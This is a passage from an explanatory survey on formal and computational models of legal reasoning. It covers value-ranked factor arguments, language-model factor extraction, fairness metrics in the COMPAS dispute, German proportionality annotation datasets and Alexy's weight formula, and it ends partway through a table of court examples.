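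The ranking of values can largely determine which side wins. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) models a dispute in which one argument is that a customer negligently shared login credentials. Each argument carries a value, such as customer protection, fairness or the security of the system. The example assumes an order among these values, and three arguments then defeat all their attackers because they serve the highest-ranked value. The paper presents it as an advantage that one can see which party is preferred before considering all the arguments. A losing party might see that as a defect, especially since the paper accepts that different courts may rank the values differently.

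*Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) shows that formal proof does not remove this dependence. Its computer model derives a ruling for Pierson from premises in which legal stability outranks individual will, and a ruling for Post from a different set of premises. The software can confirm that each ruling follows from its premises, but choosing between the premises is still a value judgement.

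### Deciding whether a factor is present

So far the factors themselves have looked like plain facts. Yet "did not possess the animal" already contains a decision about where possession begins. Bench-Capon and Sartor replace it with a HYPO-style dimension for the hunter's control over the animal:

no contact → seen → started → wounded → mortally wounded → captured

A yes-or-no factor requires cutting this scale somewhere. Post's pursuit of the fox counts for Pierson if the cut comes at capture, but for Post if the expert puts it at giving chase. The court in *Pierson* referred to animals "caught or mortally wounded", a third possible line. A dissenting judge held that fox hunting was useful enough for the law to protect it. The table of wild-animal factors lists none in Post's favour, so a program that used it could not reproduce the dissent.

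Judges can also disagree about a factor because they hold different values. *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon, 2024) illustrates this with *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in the plaintiff's hand. Justice Gibson, writing for the majority, held the company liable by presuming that it had been negligent. Justice Traynor agreed on the outcome but thought the company should pay whether or not it was negligent, because that would best protect the public.

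Zurek and colleagues treat this as a disagreement over when the factor "the manufacturer is responsible" is present. They give each judge numerical weights for public good and fairness, and a judge accepts the factor if the values it promotes at least balance those it harms. Under these weights, Gibson accepts it where negligence can be presumed but not where the company was careful. Traynor accepts it even if an outsider sabotaged the bottle. With three imaginary judges added, the court finds for the plaintiff by three to two on the facts of *Escola*, but would find for the company by three to two if an employee had sabotaged the bottle.

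The researchers chose the numbers to match the two opinions, so the model cannot prove that values caused the disagreement. It does show why clear instructions may not produce consistent coding. Two lawyers could agree on everything that happened to the bottle and still record different factors.

### Changing priorities and new factors

Anyone who uses a list of priorities also assumes that courts keep ranking values in the same way. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept that the order can differ between jurisdictions and change over time. Their example pools decisions from two countries over 137 years. That is harmless in an illustration, but a court system that did the same would have to show that priorities drawn from old or foreign decisions still applied in its own courts.

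New cases can also bring new factors. *Young* was the first of the three in which the defendant was also earning a living, so no one could tell from *Pierson* or *Keeble* how much that mattered. An expert can add the factor once someone notices it, but until then the program will treat *Young* as a weaker version of *Keeble*. Some critics argue that no list of factors can capture everything that matters in a particular case.

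### The case for explicit factors

Defenders of the method can accept much of this, because they claim that it makes value judgements visible, not that it removes them. Bench-Capon and Sartor make this point about priorities that no precedent supports. Once a party has to write such a priority down, the other side knows exactly what to dispute. The duck hunter's neighbour, for example, would have to argue that less litigation matters more than productivity, rather than just say that the case feels different from *Keeble*.

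This is an advantage over the Strasbourg model that Namazov and colleagues examined, whose extracted reasons were often fragments of sentences. The trade secrets programs that Bex and Prakken describe suggest that it need not reduce accuracy much. Explicit factors also make some errors easy to detect by machine. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated test for arguments that language models write from precedents. The test checks whether a model invents factors, whether it uses the ones it has, and whether it abstains when it should.

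The advantage is limited, because a litigant can challenge a factor or priority that appears in the program, but an omission is much harder to spot. Post's lawyer would see "no possession" in the table and could contest it. He would notice that the point about the usefulness of fox hunting was missing only if he already had it in mind or went back to the judgment.

### Finding factors with language models

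The main practical obstacle has been the labour of annotating cases with factors. Mumford notes that decisions of the European Court of Human Rights are easy to obtain, but versions annotated with factors are not. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, therefore had people annotate some of the decisions and trained models to assign factors at three levels of abstraction. More recent work uses large language models to propose factors for a field or to decide which factors from an existing list are present in a case.

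In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) tried the first task on American cases about whether police had reasonable suspicion that a driver was carrying drugs. With a little human help, language models turned court opinions into a list of factors with definitions. These factors predicted outcomes moderately well, but not as well as factors experts had defined.

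*Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* reports that both the human lists and the models' lists included proposals with no legal meaning for the question. One was the officer's training and experience, which opinions often mention but which is not a factor. Another was whether a dog had detected drugs, but the police bring in the dog only after they have reasonable suspicion. One model also found a passage about smugglers who wrap drugs in Christmas paper to look like innocent travellers. The researchers had not known of the passage, and thought disguise might belong on their list, as a new factor or as part of "suspicious luggage".

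Ali, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentation and Judgement Factors*, removed the expert from the refining stage, using 104 vehicle insurance disputes and 72 life insurance disputes from an Indian consumer court. A language model generates factors, criticises them and repairs the rejected ones, using a separate prompt for each step. It also labels each factor with the side it favours. Many results are sensible, such as "the stolen vehicle was parked at a safe location" for the insured person. But at the criticism step, the model also accepted that a survey report favoured the insurance company when it found more damage than the insured person had first claimed. That looks the wrong way round, since such a report would normally support a larger payment. Such a mistake is serious because it turns a reason for one party into a reason for the other.

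For the second task, Zhang and Ashley had a language model write thousands of short passages, each built around one CATO factor, and had other models check the labels. Human reviewers who could not see the labels agreed with them on 217 of 220 passages, or 98.6%. This is weak evidence that reviewers would agree as often on labels for court opinions. The researchers had already discarded passages in which the models did not confirm the intended factor, which probably removed many of the doubtful ones. Real cases are also longer, combine several factors and contain disputed facts.

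In the same study, researchers tested whether three small language models represent the factors internally by training simple classifiers on the numbers each model computes while reading a passage. They measured each classifier by AUC, the chance that it scores a passage with the factor higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For every factor, the best classifier reached at least 0.998. But a classifier trained only on words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so the result does not show that the models represent the legal concept behind the wording. In one model, the same internal feature was the best single signal for two different factors: that someone could reverse-engineer the product, and that the defendant had done so.

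*LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) compared how accurately judgments were predicted by a system that finds factors by keywords alone and one that also uses a language model. Accuracy rose with the language model from 82.22% to 85.12% on cases of abuse of power and dereliction of duty, and by 1.2 points to 90.27% on personal injury cases. These figures do not measure whether a lawyer would recognise the factors.

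The evidence is stronger for using a language model as an assistant. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, suggested factor labels for sentences in drug-stop opinions and human experts made the final choice. The suggestions made the experts faster without reducing the quality of the labels, and the experts did not rely on them completely.

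## Turning fairness into measurements

Factors record why one side should win a particular case, whereas most computer scientists who study fairness measure how a system's results compare across groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. These comparisons therefore need many cases, and they mainly measure equal treatment, not whether a procedure was fair. The best-known examples concern risk tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American judges have used the tools' scores to help decide bail and, in some states, sentences.

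### Three definitions

Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out several tests of whether it treats two groups fairly, including these:

- **Equal selection rates:** the tool flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the tool wrongly flags the same share of each group's non-reoffenders, and it misses the same share of each group's reoffenders.
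- **Equal predictive value:** the same share of flagged people in each group goes on to reoffend. In other words, the flags have the same precision in both groups.

Equal selection rates can make sense for hiring or university admissions, but Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. Most of the debate has been about predictive value and error rates. Predictive value compares people who have the same score when the judge decides, while error rates compare people who later behave the same way. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why each matters. If predictive value differs, so that the same score means a higher risk in one group than in the other, a judge has a reason to treat people with that score differently depending on their group. If error rates differ, non-reoffenders in one group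 get higher scores than those in the other, though they have done nothing to deserve it.

### Why the definitions conflict

The table shows a tool applied to two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% |
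| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

The tool has the same predictive value in both groups, with two wrong flags for every three right ones, and it misses reoffenders equally often in each. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more right flags and therefore more wrong ones, and the wrong flags are spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

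Chouldechova's formula makes the connection exact:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, p is the share of the group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FNR is the share of reoffenders missed. The formula gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B. The only input that differs between the groups is p. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

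A developer can shift the unfairness from one measure to another. If the tool wrongly flagged only 10% of group A's non-reoffenders and 60% of its flags were still right, it would make 50 wrong flags and 75 right ones, missing 425 of the 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group. On real data, she found that even a small difference in predictive value allowed a wide range of error rates.

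The choice matters most when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. If each flag adds 12 months to a sentence, group A's non-reoffenders serve an average of 12 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 3.6 months more than group B's.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of flags. A tool can satisfy both kinds of fairness only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, and it can come close only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk unaided. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a system as fair, although approximate fairness remains possible.

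### The COMPAS dispute

This mathematics grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a risk tool sold by the American company Northpointe. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was rearrested within two years. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

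The table shows the main results, based on the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Flagged" means a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
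| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row shows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right, because they measured different things. Because the base rates were 51% and 39% and the predictive values were nearly equal, the error rates had to differ.

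Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off for a flag was too low, but Chouldechova found a large gap at a higher cut-off too. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of being flagged among people who were not arrested again were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Her formula explains why some gap was unavoidable, but it doesn't show that the gap was acceptable.

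### Re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending

Both sides counted someone as a reoffender if the police arrested them again, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the "non-reoffenders" in the data had therefore probably committed new crimes, and the comparison between groups could be wrong if the police catch offenders from one group more often.

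Suppose that, in the example with two groups of 1,000, 500 people in group B also reoffended, but the police caught only 200 of them. If 50 of the 300 who escaped arrest were among the 80 "wrong" flags, 85% of group B's flags would be right, against 60% in group A. The tool would also have missed 66% of group B's reoffenders, not the 40% calculated from arrests. It would look equally reliable for both groups on the arrest data while being much more lenient towards group B.

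There is good evidence that police arrest Black people more readily for drug and traffic offences, so some researchers use only arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this approach on police records from 16 American states. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests. The direction of the error depends on the crime and the place, so no single correction for race would fix the labels.

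A faulty proxy also affects tests for bias. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that researchers often compare people with similar arrest histories. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, people from different groups with the same record have committed different amounts of crime, and the tool looks less biased than it is. Adding more data does not necessarily help. In a simulation in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), a complex model predicted arrests better than a simple one but, in some settings, predicted offending worse.

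Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this problem to challenge the common view that making a risk tool fairer reduces its accuracy and so endangers the public. If re-arrest is a biased measure of crime, a model that predicts re-arrest less well may be no worse at predicting crime, and could be better. This seems right as an objection to that view, but an actual gain is harder to show because, as they acknowledge, reliable figures exist only for who is arrested, not for who commits crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) takes a more modest approach with COMPAS, reporting how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding.

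### What the law asks that the numbers leave out

Even perfect labels would leave much of legal fairness unmeasured. Paul Zilly, convicted of theft in Wisconsin, first heard of his COMPAS score at his sentencing hearing. ProPublica found that defendants rarely had a chance to challenge their scores and that Northpointe kept its calculations secret. Publishing the calculations and letting every defendant contest mistakes before the hearing would have made the procedure much fairer, but all three measures would have stayed the same unless some scores had changed as a result.

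Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, compare the vocabulary of machine learning with American anti-discrimination law as it stood in 2019. Several terms appear in both with different meanings:

| Term | In machine learning | In American law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | An unjust correlation between a protected trait and a result | Mainly a matter of motive, intent and causation |
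| Disparate treatment | Using the protected trait as an input | Acting with discriminatory intent |
| Disparate impact | Different results for different groups | Different results that lack an adequate justification |
| Procedural fairness | Choosing acceptable inputs for a model | A sound process around the decision, including ways to contest it |

Showing a gap between groups is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The defendant can then try to justify the gap, and the claimant can respond that a less discriminatory method would have served the same purpose. None of the three statistical definitions accounts for these arguments. A tool with unequal selection rates fails to meet the first definition whether or not its owner can justify them.

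Correcting unequal results can itself create a legal problem. In *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been promoted. The US Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Some researchers conclude that the law may forbid adjusting an algorithm's results after the fact. Others read the case more narrowly, because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam.

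*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns that a company might tell a judge it has mathematically proved its algorithm fair. The proof could be correct but apply to only one definition of fairness, so the judge would need to ask which definition the company used and what it counted as reoffending.

### Damages awards as a measure of unfairness

If the definitions conflict, someone has to choose between them. Some researchers ask the public which one seems fairest. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that this approach assumes people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it, and cites the American dispute over affirmative action as a counterexample.

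Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020), in *Legally grounded fairness objectives*, would take the answer from the courts. They imagine that people sue over a tool's decisions, and they measure its unfairness by the damages it could expect to pay:

expected damages = Σₘ P(m) × Σₓ C(tool's decision on x, decision on x under m)

Here m is a definition of fairness, P(m) is the probability that a court would prefer it, and x is a person the tool has classified. C is the award if that definition would have led to a different decision, and zero otherwise. Suppose lawyers think there is a 70% chance that a court would prefer equal error rates. If that definition would have changed the decision for ten people, with an award of £5,000 each, it adds 0.7 × £50,000 = £35,000 to the total. The developer then picks the cut-off scores that minimise the total.

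Holden-Sim and colleagues tried this with a model trained on the COMPAS data. The gap between the groups in wrongful flags fell from 16.2 to 3.3 percentage points, and the gap in selection rates fell from 23.6 to 2.9. Accuracy dropped slightly, from 67.0% to 65.7%. But the method widened the gap in predictive value, another measure of fairness, from 6.2 to 15.4 points.

This approach is attractive because courts already put a price on harm, and they are more publicly accountable than a team of programmers. Many jurisdictions also publish the damages their courts award. P(m) is harder to find because most legal systems do not explicitly use formal fairness measures, so lawyers would have to estimate it. Two illustrative scenarios used 0 and 1 in place of real legal costs. A compromise between two fairness definitions had the lowest cost when only changing a decision to "high risk" carried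 a cost, but following one definition alone cost less when only the opposite change did. The best choice therefore depends on the size of the awards, and these scenarios cannot show which choice would be best with real awards.

Real awards would also be flawed as labels, because they cover only people who sue and win, and the researchers accept that courts have biases too. Awards based on lost earnings would set a lower cost for misclassifying a poor person than a rich one. The method also gave Black and white defendants different cut-offs (0.54 and 0.41), and after *Ricci* a developer could not safely assume that an American court would allow that.

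### Fairness in sentencing

In November 2023, about 40 mathematicians, statisticians, AI researchers, barristers and officials met online for three days in a study group called Mathematics for Justice. One team looked at whether AI could support fairer sentencing. *AI be the judge* (Freiberger, 2024) reports that the team found no ready way to translate fairness into something an algorithm could use.

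Lawyers usually explain fair sentencing through consistency, which means treating people equally, and proportionality, which here means fitting the sentence to the seriousness of the crime. Neither has a clear definition. For example, consistency is hard to define when the offender was drunk, because courts usually treat intoxication as making an offence worse, but it can also be seen as reducing the offender's responsibility. A dataset column for "offender was drunk" therefore could not always count towards a harsher sentence or always towards a lighter one, let alone by a fixed amount.

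Proportionality depends on what a sentence is for. Tiarks explains in *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing* (2021) that the law in England and Wales lists five purposes, including punishment, rehabilitation and protecting the public, and does not rank them. In one case, a man with mental health problems had seriously injured someone with a hammer. The Crown Court judge focused on treatment and imposed a three-year community order. The Court of Appeal thought he deserved retributive punishment and replaced the order with five years in prison.

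*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) offers a useful way to describe this disagreement. It starts from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally, and argues that someone must first decide what makes two people equal for the purpose at hand. A judge who aims at rehabilitation would compare the man with the hammer to other offenders who need treatment, while one who aims at punishment would compare him to others who caused similar injuries. Both judges could be consistent, but they would look erratic in a dataset that recorded only their sentences.

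The study group did sketch a formula. Budd's *Report on the V-KEMS/IMI Virtual Study Group* describes a severity index that adds up the harm done:

S = a₁a₂K + b₁b₂M + r₁r₂C + …

K is the number of people killed, M the amount of money stolen and C the number of cars crashed. In each pair of weights, one reflects how the offender committed the crime and the other how serious that type of crime is relative to the others. The quantities are easy to count, but the weights contain nearly all the value judgement. Someone would still have to decide how much stolen money is as bad as a death, because the formula includes no method for working that out.

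### The case for measuring anyway

Defenders of measurement can reply that without it, nobody would have known about the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. New York State began using the tool for people on probation in 2001 but didn't publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012. That study covered more than 16,000 people and found the tool 71% accurate, but did not compare racial groups. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the gap in Florida either, since ProPublica found it was almost the same for Black and white defendants.

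Xiang and Raji add that discrimination should in theory be easier to measure in an algorithm than in human decisions, which are much messier. An auditor can run the same program on thousands of cases and count the results. But the auditor needs to know each person's race or sex, so rules that keep such information out of a system to prevent discrimination can also make it harder to detect.

This is a strong argument for measuring, provided people treat a gap as a reason to investigate. In Budd's hypothetical example, courts send more men than women to prison for theft. The cause might be bias, or it might be that more of the men used force or threats. Data on how each theft was committed could help separate the two explanations, but a court would still have to decide whether the use of force justified the whole difference.

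## Coding proportionality

Proportionality has a clearer structure in constitutional law than in sentencing. When a law limits a constitutional right, courts in Germany and many other countries apply a four-step test, so annotators can look for each step in a judgment. The last step, balancing, is the hardest to convert into data, and some legal theorists have tried to express it as a formula.

### The four steps in one decision

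The German state of Hesse once required people who submitted building plans for approval to hold certain professional qualifications. The Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the state could justify this interference with their freedom to practise an occupation (BVerfGE 68, 272). In *Classifying proportionality*, Lüders and Stohlmann (2024) use ten sentences from the decision to show how they label a proportionality test.

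| Sentences | The court's reasoning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The legislature wanted better buildings, and it could also rely on public safety and on easing the work of the permit offices | Legitimate aim |
| 4 | Requiring qualifications was suitable and necessary for these aims | Suitability and necessity |
| 5 | The court could see no other rule that would achieve them with less effect on the occupation | Necessity |
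| 6 | The requirement was not unreasonably high, since master craftsmen could also submit plans for simpler projects | Balancing |
| 7 | At most, one could doubt whether all the simpler projects needed a qualified designer | Balancing |
| 8–10 | The law already distinguished several kinds of project, the constitution did not demand finer distinctions, and officials could waive the requirement for technically simple structures | Balancing |

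A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. It is necessary if no equally effective measure would limit the right less. In the balancing step, the court then decides whether the benefit is worth the burden on the people affected.

The Hessian decision takes the steps in the usual order but gives them very unequal space. Suitability gets part of one sentence, with no separate reasons. The labels also don't record whether a sentence counts for or against the law, so they don't show that the court found it proportionate. Sentence 7 raises a doubt about the law and sentence 9 dismisses that doubt, but both are labelled "balancing".

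In other decisions, the court may skip steps, leave them unnamed or break off to discuss something else. Some tests are a single sentence, which often just states that the measure passes, while another test is 314 sentences long.

### The German dataset

Lüders and Stohlmann drew 300 decisions at random from the 3,371 that the court's two senates published in the official reports between 1951 and 2021. The sample contains 54,929 sentences. The annotators first separated the merits, where the court decides the legal dispute, from the facts and the questions of admissibility. They then looked for proportionality only in the 24,577 sentences on the merits, which reduced the risk of labelling a party's argument that the court was only repeating.

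Thirteen people who had studied law in Germany for at least four semesters labelled the sentences. They could give a sentence several labels, and they used "unspecific" for sentences that belonged to a test but to none of the four steps. The written guidelines described typical cases and told annotators to rely on their legal training for the rest. Three annotators read each of the first 85 decisions, in two rounds, and two read each of the other 215.

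The table shows their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows for more than two annotators.

| Label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Suitability | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Necessity | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Balancing | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Unspecific | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Any of these | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

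Annotators agreed more about balancing than about suitability, even though balancing involves far more value judgement. They only had to recognise that the court was weighing interests, not decide whether it had weighed them correctly. Legitimate aims were harder to spot at first, perhaps because courts also discuss a law's purpose when they are not testing its proportionality.

When annotators disagreed, an expert chose the gold label, and a group of experts discussed the most difficult cases. All the experts had finished law school and done academic work on proportionality. This is better than a majority vote, which cannot settle a disagreement between two people. It still gives a contested sentence a single answer, but the published dataset, *Verhältnismäßigkeit* (German for proportionality), also includes each annotator's labels, so later researchers can find the sentences that annotators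 disagreed on.

In the finished labels, the proportionality test appears in only 60 of the 245 decisions that reached the merits, and in 2,870 sentences, or 11.7% of those on the merits. That is less common than legal scholars have suggested by calling proportionality "omnipresent" in constitutional law.

### Finding the test automatically

Lüders and Stohlmann then trained models to decide whether a sentence belongs to a proportionality test, without identifying the step. Their best model classified 90.5% of sentences correctly. Because sentences from such tests are rare, a program that always answers "no" classified 87.2% correctly.

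| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.872 |
| Expert-written rules that look for typical phrases | 0.893 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 0.884 |
| German BERT, reading each sentence alone | 0.486 | 0.327 | 0.390 | 0.870 |
| German BERT with added layers that read the whole sequence of sentences | 0.708 | 0.478 | 0.561 | 0.905 |

BERT is a language model from 2018, much smaller than current ones. The best version found fewer than half of the sentences it was meant to find, and none of the models the researchers tried had a recall above 0.5. The phrase-matching rules show one reason. When the court uses a typical phrase, it is nearly always applying or discussing the test, but most sentences in a test contain no such phrase. Sentence 8 of the Hessian decision, for example, lists the kinds of building project that the law distinguishes. A reader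 knows from the surrounding sentences that it is part of the balancing step.

To study the errors, the researchers retrained the best model and tested it on 49 decisions. It made only two mistakes in the 37 decisions without a proportionality test, so nearly all its errors came from the other 12. In one of these, it identified the beginning and end of a very long test but missed passages in between, including some where the court discussed whether the aim was legitimate. In another, the court mentioned proportionality in one sentence and then examined a fundamental right without using the test. The model still predicted a test, which many lawyers would also have expected.

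### Other ways to label a court's arguments

Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023), in *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, labelled 15,205 passages in 373 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, using 16 types of argument. Some types are parts of the proportionality test, such as whether a limit on a right has a legal basis, and others are methods of interpreting the Convention. A second label records who made the argument: the court, the applicant, the state, a third party, or an earlier body whose view the court is reporting.

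This second label is useful because a government will nearly always argue that its measure was necessary. A model that confused the government's argument with the court's finding would learn to treat almost every measure as necessary. The German researchers reduced this risk by leaving out whole sections of each decision, but that also removed the parties' arguments from the data. The Strasbourg scheme keeps those arguments and labels each one with its speaker.

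The Strasbourg rules are stricter in another way, because they allow only one type of argument per passage and passages cannot overlap. Sentence 4 of the Hessian decision, which finds the measure both suitable and necessary, has two labels in the German dataset. Under the Strasbourg rules, an annotator would have to split the sentence or choose one label.

Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, returned to the German Constitutional Court, this time to study how it works out what a law means. German lawyers traditionally recognise four methods, or canons, based on the wording, the context in the statute and related laws, the legislature's intent, and the law's objective purpose. Ringe's dataset covers 28 decisions, 15 of which have labels for every sentence of the court's reasons.

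An annotator first looks for a "reading", a sentence in which the court itself takes a position on what a particular provision means in general. The annotator then checks whether each nearby sentence supports that reading, and by which canon. Linking each argument to a reading matters because the sentence's label can depend on the reading it supports. For example, one decision states that a member of parliament loses their seat if there is a "redetermination" of the election result. The court was using this provision to interpret a different section of the electoral law, so the sentence is an argument from context, although the quotation marks alone would suggest an argument from wording.

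Ringe tested four large language models on seven yes-or-no questions of this kind, and their average F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. These scores can't fairly be compared with the lower score of 0.56 for proportionality, because Ringe's models answered each question separately, on sentences that already met the earlier conditions. A system that had to do every step itself would also miss all the arguments for any reading it missed. The two datasets also cover different parts of a judgment, since Ringe excludes sentences that are only about whether one norm is compatible with another, which is the question in a proportionality test.

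### Applied, but not necessarily applied well

All these labels record which arguments a court used. Lüders and Stohlmann state that they do not separate cases where the court merely invokes proportionality from those where it applies the test to the facts. They also note that courts often do not say which argument decided the case.

Ringe deliberately avoided judging the quality of courts' interpretations. Karl Larenz, the legal scholar whose definitions the dataset follows, thought that one official's opinion was not enough to show what the legislature intended. Ringe left out this requirement, partly because annotators would have had to decide whether the court had interpreted the law soundly. A court that relies on a single minister's speech therefore still gets the label "historical interpretation".

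These labels are descriptive, in the sense used for *Bolton v Stone*. If a milder rule would have worked just as well as the Hessian law, the court was wrong to find the law necessary, but the label "necessity" on sentence 5 would still be correct. A sentence finding that the law failed the necessity step would get the same label.

This restraint makes it easier for annotators to agree on labels. Researchers can also use the labels to study whether a court argues consistently, which some scholars regard as part of treating people equally. The risk comes when developers use the same labels to judge reasoning. A draft judgment could pass a classifier by mentioning an aim, calling the measure suitable and necessary, and adding a paragraph on balancing, without giving one good reason. Language models can already produce this outline. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason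 in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found that GPT-5.4 nearly always included the test's steps in free-speech cases, though its analysis was shallow.

### Alexy's weight formula

To check whether a court balanced correctly, someone needs a standard for correct balancing. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has proposed the best-known one. He treats constitutional rights as principles that the state should realise as far as possible, and his "law of balancing" holds that a greater sacrifice of one principle requires a more important gain for the other. Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, sets out the formula that Alexy later developed from this idea:

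W(i, j) = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here i is the right that the law limits, and j is the principle that the law serves. I is how strongly the decision affects each principle, W is the principle's abstract weight (its importance apart from the case), and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy sets I at 1 for a light interference, 2 for a moderate one and 4 for a serious one. If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the law is disproportionate, and if it is below 1, the law stands.

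Suppose a law lets the police store everyone's phone records. The interference with privacy would be serious (4), but the evidence that the police would use the records so intrusively is uncertain (0.5). The gain for public safety is moderate (2) and well established (1). Both principles have an abstract weight of 2. The formula gives

(4 × 2 × 0.5) / (2 × 2 × 1) = 4 / 4 = 1

This is a tie. Now suppose that a serious interference scores 3 instead of 4:

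(3 × 2 × 0.5) / (2 × 2 × 1) = 3 / 4 = 0.75

The law now stands, but with a score of 5 the result would be 1.25 and the law would fall. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, safety or the evidence. The abstract weights cancel out, so the result depends only on whether a serious interference is more or less than twice as bad as a moderate one.

Petersen objects that "light", "moderate" and "serious" form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. Multiplying and dividing such values makes no sense, and he points out that Alexy could just as well have chosen 1, 10 and 15 for them.

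The choice of numbers can change which side wins only when the inputs favour different sides, and that is where the choice is hardest to defend. If one side is at least as strong on all three inputs, any numbers that keep the order will favour that side or give a tie. Alexy cites a decision in which the German court upheld compulsory health warnings on tobacco. If the warnings are a light burden on producers and a large gain for health, and producers have no advantage in abstract weight or reliability, the producers lose with any numbers that keep the order, though few people would need a formula to decide that case.

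### Values without a common measure

The formula also compares privacy with safety, so a better scale for privacy would not be enough. Critics such as Jürgen Habermas argue that these values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of measurement. They conclude that judges who balance them decide irrationally.

Petersen accepts that balancing often compares incommensurable values, but he does not think this makes it irrational, since people make such choices all the time. A country that regulates abortion has to choose between the embryo's life and the woman's control over her own body, whether or not the two can be measured on the same scale. Even the critics agree that someone must choose, but they object mainly to judges doing it instead of an elected legislature.

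If the weights in a proportionality dataset come from past judgments, the system will carry forward the choices of earlier judges. If developers pick the weights instead, people with no public office will have made those choices. In both cases the output is a number, which can look more objective than the choice behind it.

### How the German court strikes down laws

Alexy also meant his theory to describe what the German court does, but Petersen finds that it does so only partly. The theory fits disputes between private parties, such as a case in which a satirical magazine called a man a "born murderer", and many decisions that uphold a law. Petersen also read every decision in the official reports in which the court struck down a law at the balancing step. More than 85% of them followed one or more of four narrower patterns.

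| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| The state may pursue its aim but must pay for it | Publishers in Hesse had to give state libraries a free copy of every publication. For expensive art catalogues with small print runs, the court required compensation |
| The law pursues its aim inconsistently | To protect people who might do business with them, the law required public notice when someone lost legal capacity, but only if the cause was alcoholism or squandering money. These were about 10% of cases, and the reason applied equally to the rest |
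| The law does more than its aim requires | People who trimmed horses' hooves had to qualify as farriers. The court thought theoretical knowledge of the other techniques was enough |
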